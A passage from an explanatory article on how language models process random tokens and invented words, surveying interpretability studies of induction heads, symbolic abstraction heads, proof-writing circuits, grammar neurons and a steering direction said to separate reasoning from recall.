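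Asking a model to complete a riddle from its opening words also works on closed models. If the model reproduces a long and distinctive riddle, it has almost certainly seen the text. Failure to reproduce the riddle is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because a model can learn a riddle's answer without its wording, or refuse to recite wording it has learned. Qwen3.5 closely paraphrased many riddles but completed only one almost exactly, and GPT-5.4 at first refused to complete four of the 30.

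## What models compute when the tokens are random

Asking a model to complete a riddle can show that it has seen the text, but not how it answers a question it has never seen. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can examine how the model computes its answer. Several of these studies use random tokens or invented words, as benchmarks do, to keep the model from relying on recall.

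### How an attention head works

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the text and updates these lists in a series of layers. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. For each token, a head computes three shorter lists: a query and a key, which are used to determine where information comes from, and a value, which contains the information itself. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the current token's list. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a high weight. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads each, 5,120 in total.

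### Copying a random sequence

One of the simplest tasks with random tokens is to continue a sequence that has started to repeat. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied the attention heads that do this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token and makes that token more likely to be predicted next.

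Suppose that a sequence of five random tokens has started again, and the model has to predict the ninth token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | dax | mip | tor | vek | lun | dax | mip | tor |
| Copied from the position before | – | dax | mip | tor | vek | lun | dax | mip |

This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the next position, as in the bottom row. The second, the induction head, attends to the position with "tor" in the bottom row because the current token is "tor". This is position 4, where the token is "vek", so the head copies "vek" as its prediction.

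With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000<sup>5</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> sequences of five tokens, and nothing a model has learned about "tor" helps it predict "vek". Success premises 1 and 2 are therefore as well supported as they can be. But success premise 3 fails because the model copies the answer in the same two steps every time, which few people would call reasoning.

The model did learn the copying procedure in training. Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads appeared early, just as the models suddenly got much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. The researchers suspect that induction heads, including some that match similar tokens rather than identical ones, account for most of what models learn from a prompt. For large models, their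 evidence was mainly correlational.

### Rules over random tokens

Literal copying is not enough if the last line of a pattern uses new tokens. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts like this one:

> iac ilege iac
> ptest yi ptest
> ks ixe …

Each line follows the rule ABA, so the next token is "ks". Under the rule ABB, it would be "ixe". Neither token occurs in the first two lines, so the model has no earlier copy to continue from. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old infants on rules like these to argue that people process symbols.

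Llama 3.1 70B got 95% of these problems right after two examples. Picking one of the two tokens in the last line at random would be right half the time. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of head at work:

| Heads | Layers | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | Early | Match the second "iac" with the first and represent it as A |
| Symbolic induction heads | Middle | Use the As from the first two lines to predict another A |
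| Retrieval heads | Late | Find the token that stands for A in the last line and output "ks" |

The symbolic induction heads and the ordinary induction heads are mostly different heads. Across the model's heads, scores for the two roles had a correlation of only 0.11.

To test whether these heads cause the answer, the researchers used pairs of prompts like this:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
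| First example | iac ilege iac | ilege iac iac |
| Second example | ptest yi ptest | yi ptest ptest |
| Unfinished line | ks ixe | ixe ks |
| Rule | ABA | ABB |
| Right answer | ks | ks |

They recorded a head's output on prompt 2 and inserted it while the model processed prompt 1, a technique called activation patching. In both prompts, the examples end in the same tokens and the correct answer is "ks". If the head represented only those tokens, the swap should make no difference. If it represented A or B, the model should treat prompt 1 as ABB and shift towards "ixe", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. Some heads in the early and middle layers had this effect, at the positions predicted by the three-stage account.

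The size of the effect is the change in the model's preference for "ixe" over "ks". If *d* is the difference between the scores the model gives the two tokens, the effect is

*d*<sub>after</sub> − *d*<sub>before</sub>.

If *d* rises from −4 to −1, the effect is 3, but the model still answers "ks". A head with a large effect therefore influences the answer but may not determine it alone.

The researchers also switched off heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off heads at random or started with those that had the smallest effects, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same drop. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues based the patching results on 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the results describe how the model succeeds and reveal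 little about its errors.

The study covered 13 open models from four families. The Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were nearly perfect after ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head. The older GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared in analogies with letters and with real words, although the word analogies used partly different heads.

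### Equal scores from different methods

The training data may determine whether a model learns to compare tokens in this way. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch on prompts with one example and one unfinished line. They altered the models' internal activity to exchange the two rules and measured the flip rate, which is how often the answer changed to the one the other rule would give. A high flip rate means the model represents the rule in much the same way whatever the tokens are.

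| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 different tokens | 0% |
| 100 different tokens | 5% |
| 500 or more different tokens | Close to 100% |
| 100 different tokens, ten rules instead of two | 95% |

The models trained on 100 tokens and two rules answered new prompts correctly despite their low flip rate, so they must have used another method.

In a further experiment, Li and Webb gave some tokens fixed roles during training, so that they appeared only as A or only as B. When every token had a fixed role, a model could work out the rule by remembering the third token's role, without comparing that token with the first two. Accuracy on new prompts of the same kind stayed near 100%, but the flip rate fell to almost zero, from 98% with no fixed roles. When Li and Webb then reversed the roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with a larger vocabulary still succeeded.

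So two models can have the same near-perfect score on new combinations of meaningless tokens even though only one has learned the rule. The other has learned facts about the tokens. Models can also learn facts about invented words if a benchmark uses the words in regular patterns. Hermann and colleagues shuffled their "ent212" markers to prevent this.

With small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after the models had learned to answer correctly. A model may therefore start with a shortcut and later learn the rule, while its score barely changes.

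### Following the wumpuses through a model

A PrOntoQA proof takes more steps than an ABA pattern, and its sentences are in English. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama 2 7B writes such proofs. In one item, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses, and Max is a lempus. The model has to decide whether Max is bright. It writes that Max is a lempus, lempuses are tumpuses, Max is a tumpus, tumpuses are bright, and Max is bright.

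Dutta and colleagues divided the task into ten subtasks of three types: choosing what to write next, copying a statement, and drawing a conclusion from two statements. The groups of attention heads for the three types overlapped heavily, although the researchers had expected them to be separate. The heads they had identified for drawing conclusions could also copy statements and choose what to write next. About 400 of the model's 1,024 heads were enough to keep over 90% of its accuracy.

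In the first half of the network, heads moved information between related creatures, for example from "lempus" to "tumpus". The heads that wrote the answer were all in the second half. The researchers think that mechanisms similar to induction heads work together in these proofs, which fits the shortcut of following words from sentence to sentence. However, the model's activity held some information about whether two creatures were positively related, negatively related or unrelated. A small network trained on this activity could distinguish the three cases, but a linear classifier could not, so the small network may have worked out some of the relationships itself.

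The answer also reached the output by several routes at once. When the next word was "tumpus", some attention heads copied it from the question, some from the proof the model had written so far, and some from the solved examples in the prompt, where the same word had a different role. Copying from the examples can produce the correct word without using the facts in the question, though this became less common as the proof went on. A correct written proof therefore does not fully show how the model reached its answer.

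### Grammar without meaning

Another question is whether models process nonsense sentences with the same parts as ordinary ones. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) compares how six open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters process two kinds of grammar. Hierarchical grammars follow the phrase structure of real languages, as in "a woman reads a chapter". Linear grammars place words by position, which no human language is thought to do. For example, one rule always puts "doesn't" fifth, as in "a woman reads a doesn't chapter".

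After ten solved examples, the models judged whether a new sentence followed the rule. The researchers identified the 1% of neurons with the most influence on these judgements. The hierarchical grammars shared many of these neurons with one another but few with the linear grammars. Switching off the neurons for hierarchical grammars usually hurt the models' judgements of hierarchical sentences most, although this was less consistent in the smaller models and in Japanese.

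The researchers then replaced every English word with an invented one. The models did worse, in some cases not much better than guessing, but many of the same neurons were involved in processing the nonsense sentences as the ordinary ones. Switching off the neurons identified using ordinary hierarchical sentences also reduced accuracy on the nonsense versions. In people, by contrast, the brain's language areas respond more weakly to nonsense sentences than to ordinary ones.

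This is good evidence that the neurons do not depend on the words' meanings, but it is less clear that they process hierarchical structure. The researchers made the incorrect hierarchical sentences by swapping the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a". In English, all three kinds of incorrect hierarchical sentence therefore end in an article, so a solver could spot them from the last word. This also works in the nonsense version, because each English word always has the same replacement. The linear grammars share no such clue. Some of the overlap among hierarchical grammars may come from this clue.

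### Does one direction separate reasoning from recall?

If a model's internal activity showed whether it was reasoning or recalling, researchers would not need invented words to find out. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, report something close to this in four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With essentially the same method as Bertolazzi and colleagues, they found a direction *r* that separates questions that require reasoning, such as maths problems, from questions that require memory, such as the name of a capital city. They then steered the model by changing its activity *h* to

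*h* + *αr*,

where a positive *α* moves it towards reasoning and a negative *α* towards recall.

GPT-4o had rated how much reasoning each question in MMLU-Pro required, and these ratings agreed well with the questions' positions along the direction. The Spearman correlation was 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B. Steering also improved the models' scores (in per cent):

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU-Pro, memory |
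|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 |

The researchers steered towards reasoning for the first two sets and towards recall for the third, so they had to know in advance which kind of question they were asking. They also steered Llama on 184 questions that it had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction did not match GPT-4o's rating. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0 to 21%, but it could not have fallen, and guessing among MMLU-Pro's ten options would get about 10% right.

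A more relevant comparison is between GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and other details in 100 GSM8K problems. Steering the models away from reasoning lowered their scores more on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could answer some of it from memory. This resembles a drop argument, but it compares the effect of steering on the two sets, not just their scores.

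The direction may partly reflect what a question is about. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, using 400 questions with similar lengths in both groups. A single direction classified 99.75% of them correctly. A program that used only the words in the questions got 96.0%, so a direction that tracked whether a question sounds like a maths problem would do almost as well as one that tracked reasoning. Nabi also compared the model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems, a common way to train reasoning models. The two groups were just as easy to separate in that version, but the direction had changed considerably, with an average cosine similarity to the original of 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. This means a direction found in one version of a model can't be relied on in the next.

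Researchers could fine-tune a model on facts that use invented words, such as "gruds" and "abmes", and look for a direction in its activations that separates questions that repeat one fact from questions that combine several. Both kinds of question could use the same words, so vocabulary alone would not distinguish them.

### Symbols or positions?

Yang and colleagues regard their three stages as a form of symbol processing, with good reason. The output of the first two kinds of head contains some information about the particular tokens, but part of it represents the rule in the same way whatever the tokens are. A decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on completely different ones. The mechanism also predicts A first and then looks up the token, much as a computer program uses a variable. This is close to what Marcus says intelligent systems need,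 except that the models learned it from data. Smolensky (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, shows that transformers can in principle carry out any symbolic computation, but does not address whether they learn to.

The same results also fit a simpler description, in which the model matches and copies positions. In every ABA or ABB prompt, A is the first token of a line and B is the second, so ABA amounts to "repeat the first token" and ABB to "repeat the second token". The task therefore can't show whether the model uses variables or positions. The queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads mainly represent a token's position within its line. Li and Webb also trained a simple network with no attention heads, which received each token in a fixed slot. Its flip rate was 100%, so that test evidently does not require the three-stage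 mechanism. Even their small transformers developed only the first of the three stages and applied the rule in another way.

Longer rules can help distinguish a token's role from its position. Li and Webb's set of ten includes ABABA, where B first appears second, and AAABA, where it first appears fourth. However, their flip test for these models swapped only ABABA and ABABB, and both rules start with A followed by B. A better test would insert irrelevant tokens at varying points in each line, so that the model had to find the matching tokens wherever they were.

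The two descriptions are closer than they sound, since a computer also stores a variable's value at a position in memory. As in the wider dispute over "pattern matching", it is more useful to ask what the mechanism can do. Completing ABA takes the same few steps every time, so it does not count as reasoning under Nwadike and colleagues' search definition. A model that writes out its reasoning can repeat such steps, choosing each one based on the last, which can amount to a search. Llama 2's proofs about lempuses are a small example. But these studies used short tasks and mostly small, open models, so they provide little evidence about how a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro finds a long plan in random strings.

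The abstraction and symbolic induction heads retain traces of particular tokens, which also matters for the argument that a drop in score on new words shows reliance on memory. Yang and colleagues raise the possibility that content effects occur because models process symbols only approximately. If so, new words could lower a model's score by making its variables less distinct, even if it uses the same method as before and never relied on memory.
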